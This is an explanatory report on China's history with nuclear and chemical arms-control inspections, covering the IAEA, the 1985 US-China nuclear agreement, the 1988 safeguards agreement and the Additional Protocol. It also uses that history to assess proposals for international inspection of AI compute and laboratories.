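# China's record with arms-control inspection and what it suggests about AI inspection

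## What is an arms-control inspection, and what would an AI inspection be?

An arms-control inspection is a visit in which outsiders check whether a state is keeping a promise about weapons. The promise may be not to build a certain kind of weapon, to destroy a stockpile, or to keep a civilian industry out of military work. The inspectors come from a rival state or an international organisation. They mostly count things, read seals and meters, take samples, and compare the results with paperwork the state submitted beforehand.

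China opposed the nuclear inspection system until the 1980s. It joined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1984 and has since accepted some inspections, bargained over others and refused others. Researchers and some governments have now begun to discuss AI inspection, meaning any arrangement that lets an outside body check what a developer or a state claims about its artificial intelligence (AI) models, its training runs (the long computations that produce a model) or its computing facilities. Rival powers do not yet inspect each other's AI, so China's treatment of inspectors in older fields is some of the best evidence, though indirect, of how it might respond to AI inspection.

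Most of the history took place under five bodies or sets of agreements.

- The IAEA, founded in 1957, applies safeguards: accounting, surveillance and inspection meant to detect the removal of nuclear material from declared peaceful use.
- The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans every nuclear weapon test explosion. It has not entered into force, but the organisation preparing for it, the CTBTO, already runs a worldwide network of sensors.
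- The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons. Its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, visits civilian chemical plants as well as military sites.
- The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons and has no inspectors. Members exchange information on yearly forms, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme under the treaty until defectors exposed it.
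- In bilateral arrangements two states check each other directly. Under a missile treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors at a time lived beside a Soviet factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

### The steps of verification

Inspection is one part of verification, which means finding out whether others are complying. The full sequence has six steps, and few treaties include all of them.

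An arms-control inspection begins with a declaration, in which a state lists what it has. Liou's *Legally bound* explains that the safeguards agreements most countries have signed require a country to declare all the nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. Every later step depends on that list, and a state that means to cheat will leave the incriminating site off it. The IAEA (2021) reports that undeclared nuclear material and activities were found in the early 1990s in two states that already had full safeguards. The discovery led to the Additional Protocol, a supplement that gives the agency more information and, in most countries, access to more places.

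Instruments do much of the monitoring. The IAEA keeps cameras and seals at declared facilities. The test-ban network is larger. According to the CTBTO's *Overview of the verification regime*, it has 337 facilities, more than 90 per cent of them running, which detect shockwaves in the ground, sound in the oceans and the air, and radioactive particles. After North Korea's declared tests, member states received the location, time, depth and magnitude within two hours. States also use their own satellites and intelligence services, which arms controllers call national technical means, and they need nobody's permission to do so.

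In a routine inspection, inspectors visit a site the state has listed and check its declaration at first hand. DESNZ, the British ministry that handles chemical inspections in the United Kingdom, describes the visits to its firms this way. The IAEA carries out some 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. Routine inspections reveal little about sites the state has not listed.

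Challenge inspections are meant to reach sites that a state has not declared. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand an inspection of any location in another member's territory, and the accused state must allow it. That state gets at least twelve hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country. The convention's Executive Council, which has 41 member states, can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members, or 31 states, vote within twelve hours to reject the request as frivolous, abusive or outside the convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

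Although the notice period is twelve hours, five days can pass between the warning and the inspectors' entry to the site. Under Part X of the convention's Verification Annex, the two sides may argue for three days about the site's boundary, and the inspected state has up to 108 hours from the team's arrival in the country to let it inside. In the meantime, the inspectors may film the exits and examine departing vehicles, but they may not search people or private cars on the way out.

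The OPCW confirmed in its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) that no member had requested a challenge inspection since the procedure became available in 1997. Members worried about Syria and other cases asked for ad hoc missions instead.

Once inspectors are inside, managed access governs what the host may hide. The convention lets the host remove papers, shroud equipment, log off computers, restrict chemical analysis to whether listed substances are present or absent, and have inspectors choose a sample of buildings instead of seeing them all. The host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it hid is unrelated to the suspected violation, for instance by lifting part of a shroud or letting an inspector look in from a doorway. It may not cite national security to conceal a violation. This arrangement is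 workable because inspectors only need to know whether a banned activity is going on, and they can often find that out without learning how the plant makes its legal products.

The last step is a finding. Under the chemical convention, inspectors report the facts and how much access they got, but they do not make the finding themselves. The Executive Council then considers whether a violation took place and whether the accuser abused its right to ask for an inspection. In nuclear cases, the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors can refer a state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how Iran's case went through this whole process. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, inspectors found violations, the IAEA reported the case, and sanctions followed. Verification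 ends with governments voting, and China has a veto on the Security Council.

### Why China's nuclear inspections are a choice

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, so it is a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, along with the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom and France. Every other member counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

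Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, but it doesn't require this of the five nuclear-weapon states, including China. Joining the IAEA doesn't create the duty either, because the agency's Statute authorises safeguards without making them a condition of membership. China could therefore have joined the agency in 1984 and never admitted an inspector. China's one firm obligation about inspection under the treaty concerns its exports. Like every other treaty member, it may supply nuclear material and specialised equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states only if safeguards cover the material there.

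All five nuclear-weapon states have nonetheless signed voluntary offer agreements, under which a state lists civilian facilities and the IAEA picks some of them to inspect. (The terms of China's agreement need separate treatment.) According to *Voluntary Offer Agreement*, published by the British nuclear regulator ONR, countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage, and the offers were meant to ease that fear. Detecting secret bomb programmes was not the main purpose, because these states are allowed to have nuclear weapons.

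China's nuclear inspection record mostly shows how much access it will volunteer. Its voluntary agreement is binding once in force, but China chose whether to sign and which facilities to list. The chemical convention places the same obligations on every member, so China's record there is better evidence of how it behaves under a common rule. AI is currently closer to the nuclear case, because no treaty obliges any state to open its AI laboratories to foreign inspectors.

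### What AI inspectors could look at

Most proposals for AI inspection focus on compute, the specialised chips and computing time behind AI models, much as nuclear inspection focuses on uranium. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the reasons. Chips are physical and countable, large clusters of them are hard to hide, and a single company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy.

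The main forms now under discussion run roughly as follows, from the least intrusive to the most.

1. Incident notices. A developer or government tells others that something has gone wrong, such as the theft of a model or a system acting outside its operators' control. The notice reveals one event, after the fact, as the sender describes it. Its nearest relative in arms control is the test-ban treaty's voluntary notice of very large chemical explosions, which keeps other states from mistaking a mining blast for a bomb.

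2. Declarations of large training runs. The Board describes a scheme in which developers notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the computing power confirms the notice before granting access. Outsiders would learn who is training, where and at roughly what scale. They would not learn what the finished model can do, and a developer might escape by renting capacity in another jurisdiction or splitting the work among smaller data centres.

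3. Visits to declared data centres. Inspectors would count chips, look at power supply and cabling, and compare what they see with the declaration. This would establish how much computing power is there. It would say little about what the machines computed last month. Even location and capacity can be sensitive, particularly if a military shares the building.

4. Outside evaluators working inside a laboratory. They could run tests on models, read safety records and talk to staff, and so learn about capabilities and conduct, which no chip count reveals. The techniques for understanding a model's inner workings are, in the Board's judgement, not yet good enough to verify them reliably to another party. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think that people-based checks can start comparatively quickly but are too insecure and unreliable for an agreement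 to rest on them alone. There is a staffing problem as well: Andersson Sundén and colleagues put an international inspector's pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, against $500,000 or more for a senior engineer at a leading AI company.

5. Monitoring devices on or around the chips. Tamper-detecting power meters and network monitors can report energy use and traffic patterns continuously, though not the content of a computation. Mechanisms inside the chip could attest to much more. They would take years to spread through the world's stock of hardware, and a rival would have to trust that they hold no back door.

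6. Short-notice inspection of undeclared sites. Of the six, only this is built to answer the question of whether a state has a data centre that it did not mention. Somebody must first suspect the place, probably from satellite images, electricity data or intelligence.

The order follows depth of access and how far the inspected side controls the timing, two of the criteria that Wan, Miars and colleagues use in *Trust but Quantify* to score the intensity of verification in 31 arms-control agreements. It does not track how many secrets each kind of inspection reveals, since a well-designed device might reveal less than a curious visitor. In a design sketched by Harack and colleagues, hardware in the inspected data centre produces a cryptographic commitment for each piece of code and data that passes through. This is a short string that discloses nothing but lets the owner prove later that it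 has not swapped the data. The owner then submits the real data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard, where the other side runs its tests and only the results come out. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computing are not verifiable today but could be within about five years of serious effort. Estimates collected by the Board for hardware checks between states vary more, from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

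Managed access is difficult to carry over from arms control to AI. It lets a host log off its computers during a chemical inspection, and the inspector can still do the job. An AI inspector would need to examine the computers themselves, so a host with the same right could withhold the evidence in question. Delay also matters more. A swab may still detect the breakdown products of a nerve agent after a host has stalled for five days, but a state could delete an AI model or copy it elsewhere well within that time, leaving perhaps some logs and electricity records.

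Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that AI is harder to inspect because it is dual-use. They contrast sarin, which has no civilian purpose, with chips that can train both medical models and cyberweapons. That contrast seems overstated, since the OPCW already inspects factories that use dual-use chemicals, and enriched uranium fuels power stations. Their other point, that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months while the chemical protocols of 1997 largely still work, is harder to answer. They also want some inspections to start automatically when monitoring data look wrong, because states have been so reluctant to accuse one another.

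Wan and colleagues expect oversight of the most advanced models to stay "selective and less intrusive". Their scores for arms-control treaties give this some support. The American–Russian treaty START I gets about 59 out of 100 and the Biological Weapons Convention about 19, and they attribute the gap more to political conditions than to the danger of the weapons. They chose the weights themselves, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact scores.

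### Three kinds of evidence about China

What China said in negotiations, what it signed and what it did once bound are different kinds of evidence, and they deserve different weight.

Negotiating statements are the weakest evidence. Delegations begin by asking for more than they expect to get, address third countries rather than the other negotiators, and drop positions late in the talks for reasons unrelated to the subject. The statements still show what a government worries about, and they are stronger evidence when it holds a position to the end and the final text changes to accommodate it.

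How much a state commits to by signing a treaty depends on the treaty's terms. The Biological Weapons Convention does not subject its members to inspection, so joining it is almost no evidence that a state is willing to be inspected. The test-ban treaty provides for on-site inspection, but only after it enters into force, so a state that signs it accepts a duty that has not yet begun.

A state's behaviour under a binding rule is the strongest evidence, because by then both refusing and complying have drawbacks. But that behaviour is evidence only about the kinds of access that someone has requested. In accepting the Chemical Weapons Convention, China agreed on paper to challenge inspections anywhere on its territory. No state has ever requested one, so China's response is untested, and even a long run of smooth routine visits to listed plants would not show what it would be. The evidence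 on AI inspection is thinner still because there is no treaty to sign or obey, so foreign governments can judge only from China's statements and what it does at home.

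## Why did China join the nuclear inspection system after opposing it?

Through the 1960s and 1970s Chinese leaders rejected the rules against spreading nuclear weapons, calling the Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminatory because it gave privileges to the five nuclear-weapon states. Between 1984 and 2004 China joined the IAEA, offered some of its own plants for inspection, acceded to the treaty and entered the two main groups of nuclear exporters. It took most of these steps when it wanted something from abroad, usually reactors, an end to penalties or better standing. Outside incentives therefore explain the timing better than a change of belief does, though they don't explain everything China did.

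### Entering the IAEA

China applied to join the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in September 1983. The agency's members approved the application by acclamation on 11 October, and China's membership began on 1 January 1984. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Ninth Plenary Meeting* (1984), the Chinese delegate, Wang Shu, said China was joining because it was preparing to build its first nuclear power plants and hoped to cooperate with other countries. It needed the plants because its coal and rivers were too far from its industrial coast. Wang added that China still considered the Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminatory and would not condone attempts to widen nuclear controls unilaterally. He did not promise to open Chinese reactors to inspectors, as The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1983) noted.

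Five days before the vote, the CIA predicted in *China's Entry into the IAEA* (1983) that membership would make nuclear cooperation with Japan and the United States easier. Joining would require little of China, because the agency's Statute does not oblige a member to demand safeguards on everything it exports. The CIA's analysts thought that Chinese officials almost certainly knew this. China had recently sold enriched uranium and heavy water (a material used in some reactors) to Argentina and South Africa, directly or through middlemen. It had asked its customers only for a promise of peaceful use, which it could not check without inspection rights. In July 1983 Chinese officials told the Americans that they would request safeguards on all future exports, but a month later they were vaguer with Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general.

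China also gained an advantage over Taiwan, which had held China's place in the agency until 1971. Before the vote, IAEA officials assured China that they would treat Taiwan's inspection arrangements as non-governmental and call the island "Taiwan, China". Still, the evidence that reactors influenced the decision is fairly good, because Wang named them himself and China had been negotiating with the United States over nuclear trade since 1981.

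### A trade agreement without inspectors

American companies may not export reactors or nuclear fuel to a country until it has a cooperation agreement with the United States. According to *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (Holt, Nikitin and Kerr, 2015), a history written for Congress, American and Chinese negotiators initialled a draft during President Reagan's visit to Beijing in April 1984, and the two governments signed the agreement on 23 July 1985.

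The United States wanted IAEA safeguards on whatever it supplied to China, but Kenneth Adelman, who ran the American arms control agency, told Reagan that the Chinese "adamantly refused". According to Weeks's *Sino-U.S. Nuclear Cooperation at a Crossroads*, China argued that it was a nuclear-weapon state and deserved the same treatment as the United States. Article 8 of the resulting agreement therefore provides that "bilateral safeguards are not required" (NTI, *Agreement Between the United States and China for Cooperation*). The two governments instead agreed to arrange visits and exchanges of information through diplomatic channels.

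The United States and China initialled a memorandum in 1987 with the details of visits and information exchanges under their nuclear cooperation agreement. The US Department of Energy's *Proposed Subsequent Arrangement Concerning Reciprocal Arrangements for Exchanges of Information and Visits* (1998) reproduces it. Each side would invite the other's personnel to visit every reactor supplied under the agreement once a year, during refuelling if there was any, and other supplied items at least every two years. The recipient would confirm each delivery within 30 days. On request, it would also report the material's quantity, composition and location, and how much heat the reactor had produced. Either side could ask for extra visits, but the other had to agree.

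The Department of Energy conceded that IAEA inspectors would normally visit reactors more often than this. It defended the arrangement by arguing that China already had dedicated plants for making bomb material, so it had little reason to divert American fuel, and that the fuel was too weakly enriched for a bomb anyway. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of diversion inside China, but it does less to address the fear that China would pass American know-how to another country, since checking an inventory of reactors and fuel would not reveal copied designs.

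Members of Congress objected to the missing safeguards. Representative Edward Markey asked why China should be exempt from a condition that the United States had imposed on Britain, its closest ally. Weeks adds that China had accepted reciprocal IAEA safeguards in its nuclear agreements with Argentina, Brazil and Japan. China was therefore not rejecting all inspections.

The critics also disliked Article 5, which committed each side to consider "favorably" any request to reprocess spent fuel, which separates out plutonium. The administration replied that China still could not reprocess the fuel if the United States objected.

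Their biggest worry was Pakistan, which was secretly working on a bomb. The State Department had concluded in a classified 1983 assessment that China was helping. Soon after the agreement was initialled in 1984, American intelligence reported that Chinese scientists were at Kahuta, Pakistan's uninspected uranium enrichment plant. The administration asked for new guarantees, and Chinese officials called the demand insulting. In June 1985 an American ambassador, Richard Kennedy, gave them a written summary of what American law forbade, which they endorsed orally but did not sign.

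Congress approved the agreement in December 1985 but barred export licences until the president certified that the visits would be effective, that China was not helping other countries to get nuclear weapons, and that the promise to look favourably on reprocessing would not commit the United States to approving it. Neither Reagan nor George H. W. Bush certified this. After the Chinese army killed demonstrators around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, Congress added a formal suspension of nuclear cooperation. The agreement was in force from 30 December 1985, but major nuclear trade under it could not begin for more than twelve years.

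### The offer of September 1985

On 24 September 1985, while Congress was still reviewing the agreement, China agreed to let inspectors into some of its own nuclear plants. Its delegate Zhou Ping told the IAEA's annual conference in Vienna that China would voluntarily place "some of its civilian nuclear installations" under safeguards "at an appropriate time", but did not say which ones. The announcement surprised the other delegates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. By then China was the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states that had not placed any plants under safeguards. The Soviet Union had received its first inspection the month before.

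Three American senators had asked for such an arrangement in December 1983, so the offer answered a known American complaint. Western diplomats in Vienna saw it as an attempt to build confidence in China's nuclear power programme. Another delegate, in the IAEA record of the same conference, attributed it to China's negotiations with Japan. There is a strong case that China's motive was to get reactor technology, because two prospective suppliers were pressing for safeguards at once, but the case rests on timing and on what foreigners said. One reason to doubt it is that the resulting safeguards agreement entered into force in September 1989, three months after the Tiananmen killings, when China was becoming less likely to get American reactors.

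### Acceding to the treaty

In August 1991, Premier Li Peng told the Japanese prime minister, Toshiki Kaifu, that China had decided "in principle" to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Kaifu was the first leader of a major industrial democracy to visit Beijing since the 1989 Tiananmen killings. The Los Angeles Times' *China Agrees to Sign Global Nuclear Treaty* also reports that an American undersecretary of state had travelled to Beijing in June largely to press for this, and that France had already announced its intention to join. If China had held out, it would have been the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers outside the treaty. Li said the reason for signing was that it would promote the destruction of all nuclear weapons, but he didn't explain how.

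China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 9 March 1992. It gave up little, because it joined as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, the group favoured by the inequality it had denounced. Its new obligations were a legal duty not to help other countries get nuclear weapons and the treaty's rule on exports.

The occasion China chose is good evidence that it was trying to recover its standing. The evidence for a material reward is weaker. The Bush administration did lift sanctions it had imposed over missile sales to Pakistan, but China also agreed around then to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that restricts missile exports. According to Weeks, the sanctions relief was tied to that promise. China could not buy American reactors for six more years.

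### The export pledges and Pakistan

Around its accession China also volunteered to report its nuclear trade to the IAEA. It first promised to report exports to and imports from non-nuclear-weapon states above one "effective kilogram", a unit that gives more weight to material closer to bomb grade. It later extended this to all trade in nuclear material and to exports of nuclear equipment. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2005), dates the two promises to November 1991 and July 1993, but its 2004 fact sheet gives September 1991 and February 1993. Neither Weeks nor Holt and colleagues link either promise to a particular reward. China gave up little by making them, since the agency gained information but no access.

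Stopping help to Pakistan was harder. When American diplomats raised the subject in 1982, their Chinese counterparts refused to give an "unequivocal answer", according to the National Security Archive (2004), a research group that publishes declassified documents. The archive also cautioned that the extent of official Chinese help to the Pakistani weapons programme "remains conjectural". Later reporting, described in Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009), suggested an exchange in which Pakistan helped China build an enrichment plant at Hanzhong and China supplied uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants process. If that account is right, China stood to lose a partner in enrichment as well as a customer.

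The dispute peaked in 1996, after a Chinese exporter sold Pakistan custom-built ring magnets, components of the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The Clinton administration threatened sanctions, then decided it could not show that Chinese officials had known of the sale. In May China pledged not to assist nuclear facilities outside IAEA safeguards, whether through exports, exchanges of personnel or technical cooperation. The threat of sanctions is a convincing cause of the pledge, because the pledge covered the kind of transfer at issue and came during the dispute.

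A year later, there was already disagreement about whether China had kept the pledge. Robert Einhorn, a senior State Department official, told the Senate in April 1997 that the administration had no basis to conclude that China had broken it. That June, the CIA named China as the primary source of Pakistan's nuclear-related equipment and technology in the second half of 1996. Both statements could be true, because the pledge allowed China to supply facilities that the IAEA inspected.

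The events of 1997 come closest to an open bargain. Before President Jiang Zemin visited Washington that October, Weeks listed the Clinton administration's conditions for releasing the 1985 agreement. It wanted China to uphold and expand its 1996 pledge, curtail its nuclear trade with Iran and join the Zangger Committee, a group of exporting countries whose members may sell listed items only under safeguards. China issued nuclear export regulations in September, joined the committee on 16 October and promised in a confidential letter to begin no new nuclear projects in Iran. The summit took place on 29 October, and Clinton signed the certifications in January 1998. Congress let them stand in March. China's eventual gain was large. In 2007 Westinghouse contracted to supply four reactors, at an announced value of $8 billion, and to transfer the technology so that Chinese firms could build their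 own.

China did not join the stricter Nuclear Suppliers Group until 2004. Since 1992 the group had required buyers to accept safeguards on all their declared nuclear facilities, a condition that Pakistan did not meet. On joining, China obtained the other members' consent to finish the plants it had already begun in Pakistan. It later agreed to build three more there under IAEA safeguards, which the American government called inconsistent with China's commitments to the group. China's motive for joining is less clear than in 1997, because the United States had already let the 1985 agreement take effect. Better international standing and easier licensing are plausible motives. By 2000, American officials had held up 16 technology applications because the two governments could not agree on assurances that China would not pass the technology on.

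The 1985 agreement was due to expire at the end of 2015. Its successor, which the Obama administration sent to Congress that April, permits China to reprocess American-supplied fuel and enrich it to just under 20 per cent at facilities open to safeguards. It also provides for more checking than the 1985 agreement did. If either side has concerns about how the IAEA is applying safeguards to supplied material, the two can review the design of a facility, exchange records and name people to inspect the accounting systems. Congress passed no resolution of disapproval, according to the Congressional Research Service's later edition of *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*. Holt and colleagues note that, as of 2015, China had never held nuclear material subject to American controls, so its cooperation in checking such material had not been tested.

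### Incentives or a change of belief?

Chinese leaders announced the new belief long before China acted on it consistently. Premier Zhao Ziyang said in January 1984 that China did not engage in proliferation, and Li Peng repeated the point a year later. American officials kept finding evidence of Chinese help to Pakistan for more than a decade. If conviction had been the main cause, the help should have stopped soon after the speeches. China made its firmest commitments in 1996 and 1997, when the United States could threaten a specific penalty and then offer a specific reward.

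Incentives also have a poor record over the same period. The United States withheld its reactors from China for twelve years, and for most of that time China continued its nuclear cooperation with Pakistan. The prospect of reactors seems to have worked only when China badly wanted them and the United States had said exactly what it would accept.

China also kept tightening its rules after it had been rewarded. It issued controls on dual-use nuclear exports in June 1998, and in 2002 it became the first nuclear-weapon state to bring an Additional Protocol into force. Holt and colleagues found no mention of Chinese nuclear cooperation with Iran in American intelligence reports covering 1997 to 2011. This record could reflect real conviction or, equally, continuing self-interest, because Washington still approved transfers case by case, and Einhorn told Congress that China knew a lapse would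 jeopardise future cooperation. The change in official language doesn't settle the matter either. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on the Elements of the Final Document* (2026) calls the Non-Proliferation Treaty a "cornerstone", but the treaty also protects China's privileged position as one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states.

Most of the evidence about China's motives comes from American officials, who had reason to credit their own influence, and China has published little about how it made these decisions. Incentives are still the better supported explanation for the decisions of 1985, 1996 and 1997. In 1992 and 2004, international standing probably mattered more than trade.

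Most of China's concessions concerned its exports. On its own soil, it agreed to admit inspectors to civilian plants it had chosen and American visitors to equipment the United States had supplied. A government that offered China advanced chips in return for inspecting AI laboratories China had built itself would be asking for a larger concession than China made to get reactors.

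## What can international nuclear inspectors do inside China?

In September 1985, China offered to open some of its nuclear plants to inspection. China and the IAEA signed an agreement in Vienna on 20 September 1988, and it came into force on 18 September 1989. It allows inspectors to count, measure and sample the nuclear material in plants that the agency selects from a list China provides. They have no right to enter any other site, and China can end inspections at a listed plant by notifying the agency.

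### What the 1988 agreement provides

The IAEA published its 1988 inspection agreement with China as *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989). Most of the agreement's 90 articles are accounting rules that closely follow the IAEA's standard agreement for countries without nuclear weapons. China's privileges as a nuclear-weapon state are in a handful of articles about what the agency may inspect and for how long. In the preamble, the two sides accept that the agreement's objective is "necessarily different" from that of the standard agreement.

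Under Article 1 of its safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), China accepts safeguards on the nuclear material in peaceful plants that it chooses. It must give the IAEA a list of these plants, and it may add or remove plants whenever it thinks fit. The agreement sets no minimum number and doesn't require China to list any particular type of plant. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has since described the 1985 offer as covering "its civilian nuclear facilities", but the agreement's preamble refers only to some of them.

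Under Article 2, the IAEA then selects plants from the list "from time to time". A plant counts as selected as soon as China receives the agency's notice. China can't veto a selection, though it can ask for talks if it thinks the inspections focus too heavily on certain plants.

Articles 8 and 9 protect China's secrets and let it reject inspectors. The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs. If China regards part of a plant's design as particularly sensitive, agency staff must study the documents at a place under Chinese jurisdiction. China need not hand over copies, but it must keep the documents available there in case the staff need them again. China must also consent to each inspector. The agency's director general sends China the person's name, nationality and qualifications, and China has 30 days to reply. After accepting an inspector, China can still have them removed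 immediately. If repeated refusals hamper the inspections, the director general refers the matter to the Board of Governors.

We can't learn much about China in particular from either article, because the standard agreement gives every country these protections. Article 12, however, lets China withdraw nuclear material from a selected plant by notifying the agency, and safeguards on that material then end. Article 35 requires China to give the notice in advance, "except in exceptional circumstances", and to state the date and the quantity and composition of the material. Article 34 lets China remove a whole plant from the list in much the same way. A country without nuclear weapons has no such right and may stop safeguards on material only in narrow cases, such as when the material is used up or too diluted to recover.

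Under Article 26, either side may terminate the agreement on six months' notice if, after consulting the other, it considers that the agreement no longer serves its purpose. The standard agreement, by contrast, lasts as long as the country belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

China faces penalties if it obstructs inspectors while a plant is selected. Under Articles 17 and 18, the Board can call on China to act and, if China does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, report it to the UN Security Council, where China has a veto. China would also have little reason to let a dispute get that far, since it can lawfully take the plant off the list. The absence of any public dispute under the agreement is therefore weak evidence of how China would behave if it could not remove plants.

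### One reactor, from listing to withdrawal

Suppose China builds an ordinary water-cooled power reactor of about 1,000 megawatts on its coast and adds it to the list of facilities the IAEA may inspect. The IAEA then knows only that China considers the plant peaceful and is willing to have it inspected. It can conclude nothing about the material inside, and it may never select the plant for inspection.

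If the agency selects the reactor and China receives the notice on 10 March, China has until 30 April to report all the nuclear material in the plant as it stood on 31 March. China also describes the plant's layout, how material moves through it and how the operator keeps its accounts. China and the agency try to agree within 90 days on detailed rules for the site, including the "strategic points" where inspectors will work.

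Inspectors have the widest access before those points are settled. They may visit any location where the first report, or an inspection to check it, shows nuclear material. If the fuel they find matches the report, they can conclude that China reported the plant's starting stock correctly. They can also check the design information against the building.

After that, the main tool is bookkeeping. China reports each month's arrivals and departures within 30 days of the end of the month, and the operator periodically counts everything on site. The agency compares the two:

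difference = (opening stock + arrivals − departures) − stock found by the count

If the reactor began with 300 fuel assemblies (bundles of fuel rods), received 50 and shipped out 40, the books should show 310, and a count of 310 gives a difference of zero. The real accounts must also record the uranium the reactor consumes and the plutonium it produces, which the operator calculates because nobody can weigh plutonium inside a sealed rod. Under Article 30, the agency's technical conclusion is a statement of the difference between the books and the count in one area of one plant over a given period, with the margin of error.

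Inspectors check whether the accounting records are accurate. The agreement caps routine inspection of a reactor at 50 inspector-days a year, equivalent to two people for 25 days. The agency must normally give a week's notice, but it may make some visits unannounced. Inspectors may examine the records, measure the material independently, check the operator's instruments and, if the site rules provide for it, fit seals. They may not operate the plant or give orders to its staff. Chinese officials may accompany inspectors but must not delay them.

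During a routine visit, inspectors may go only to the agreed strategic points. If something remains unexplained, the agency can ask for a special inspection, but it needs China's agreement to see additional places or information. If the two disagree, the matter goes to the agency's Board or to arbitration, and the Board can demand urgent action.

If inspectors find no discrepancies, the IAEA can conclude that the recorded material was in the reactor when they checked it. Seals help show that nobody moved it between visits. The agency can't conclude anything about a neighboring reactor it has not selected, or say whether China is making material for weapons elsewhere, which the agreement doesn't require it to investigate.

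The last stage is withdrawal. A reactor of this size discharges roughly 20 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about 200 kilograms of plutonium. If China notifies the IAEA that it will send a year's spent fuel to a plant that is not under safeguards, safeguards on that fuel end when it leaves. The IAEA can check that the fuel on its books matches the quantity in the notice and conclude that China followed the procedure. Its inspectors cannot follow the fuel to its destination, and Article 12 does not restrict how China uses it afterwards.

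A foreign supplier's contract or treaty may include such a condition. In that case, Article 22 lets the IAEA apply safeguards either to the material covered by that agreement or to other material in China of equivalent quantity and composition. If a supplier had sold China 50 tonnes of uranium fuel, for example, inspectors could track 50 tonnes of matching Chinese fuel at a different selected plant. The supplier would know that China was keeping that much material under safeguards, but might not know where its own fuel was.

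Governments could copy parts of this arrangement for AI. China has agreed in principle to let foreigners study sensitive designs in a room it controls without taking copies, and outside evaluators could read an AI company's safety records in the same way. The rest of the arrangement would be much less useful to a rival. Inspectors could count every chip in a data centre that China had chosen, but China could move a training run to another site and tell them it had been moved.

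### The Additional Protocol

The standard Additional Protocol lets inspectors visit any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They can also take environmental samples, which may reveal traces of undeclared work. The country reports on its entire fuel cycle, including uranium mines, waste sites and related research.

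China signed its own version of the Additional Protocol on 31 December 1998, and it came into force on 28 March 2002, according to the IAEA. This version is far weaker than the standard one. It gives inspectors no physical access to any facility, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2024). China must report its nuclear trade with countries without nuclear weapons and its cooperation with them on the nuclear fuel cycle. In its own account, published by the United Nations (2000), China likewise said it had undertaken to declare "any relevant information concerning its nuclear cooperation with non-nuclear-weapon States".

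China's reports under its Additional Protocol help the IAEA check on other countries. If a Chinese company helps a country build a uranium processing plant and that country hasn't declared it, the agency can ask why the two accounts differ. China had already promised in 1991 to report its trade in nuclear material voluntarily. The protocol made reporting on trade with countries without nuclear weapons a legal duty and extended it to cooperation on the fuel cycle. It does not cover China's dealings with Russia, another nuclear-weapon state.

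China secured this outcome during the talks on the model protocol in 1996 and 1997, which *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) reconstructs from the official records. Countries without nuclear weapons wanted the five nuclear-weapon states to share the burden, and important ones, such as Germany and Japan, were willing to accept the protocol partly on that condition. In October 1996, Belgium proposed a foreword under which the nuclear-weapon states would identify the measures they could apply, but China opposed it.

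By January 1997 the five had agreed on a text that let each of them choose its own measures, and the British delegate presented it as the most they would accept. Australia wanted the text to require them to consult the IAEA before choosing. China and Russia asked to remove that requirement, and the chairman dropped it in April. China also tried to remove two words committing the five to measures that would make inspections more efficient, such as quicker visas for inspectors. The United States, Japan, Britain, France and Australia objected, and the words stayed.

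When the Board met to approve the model in May 1997, each nuclear-weapon state announced what it would accept. China and Russia offered measures connected with countries that had no nuclear weapons, but not complementary access, which lets inspectors visit places outside the routine inspection list. The other three offered some access. The protocol China signed kept to its offer. This is good evidence that China's preference was firm, since it held the position throughout and the other governments eventually accepted it.

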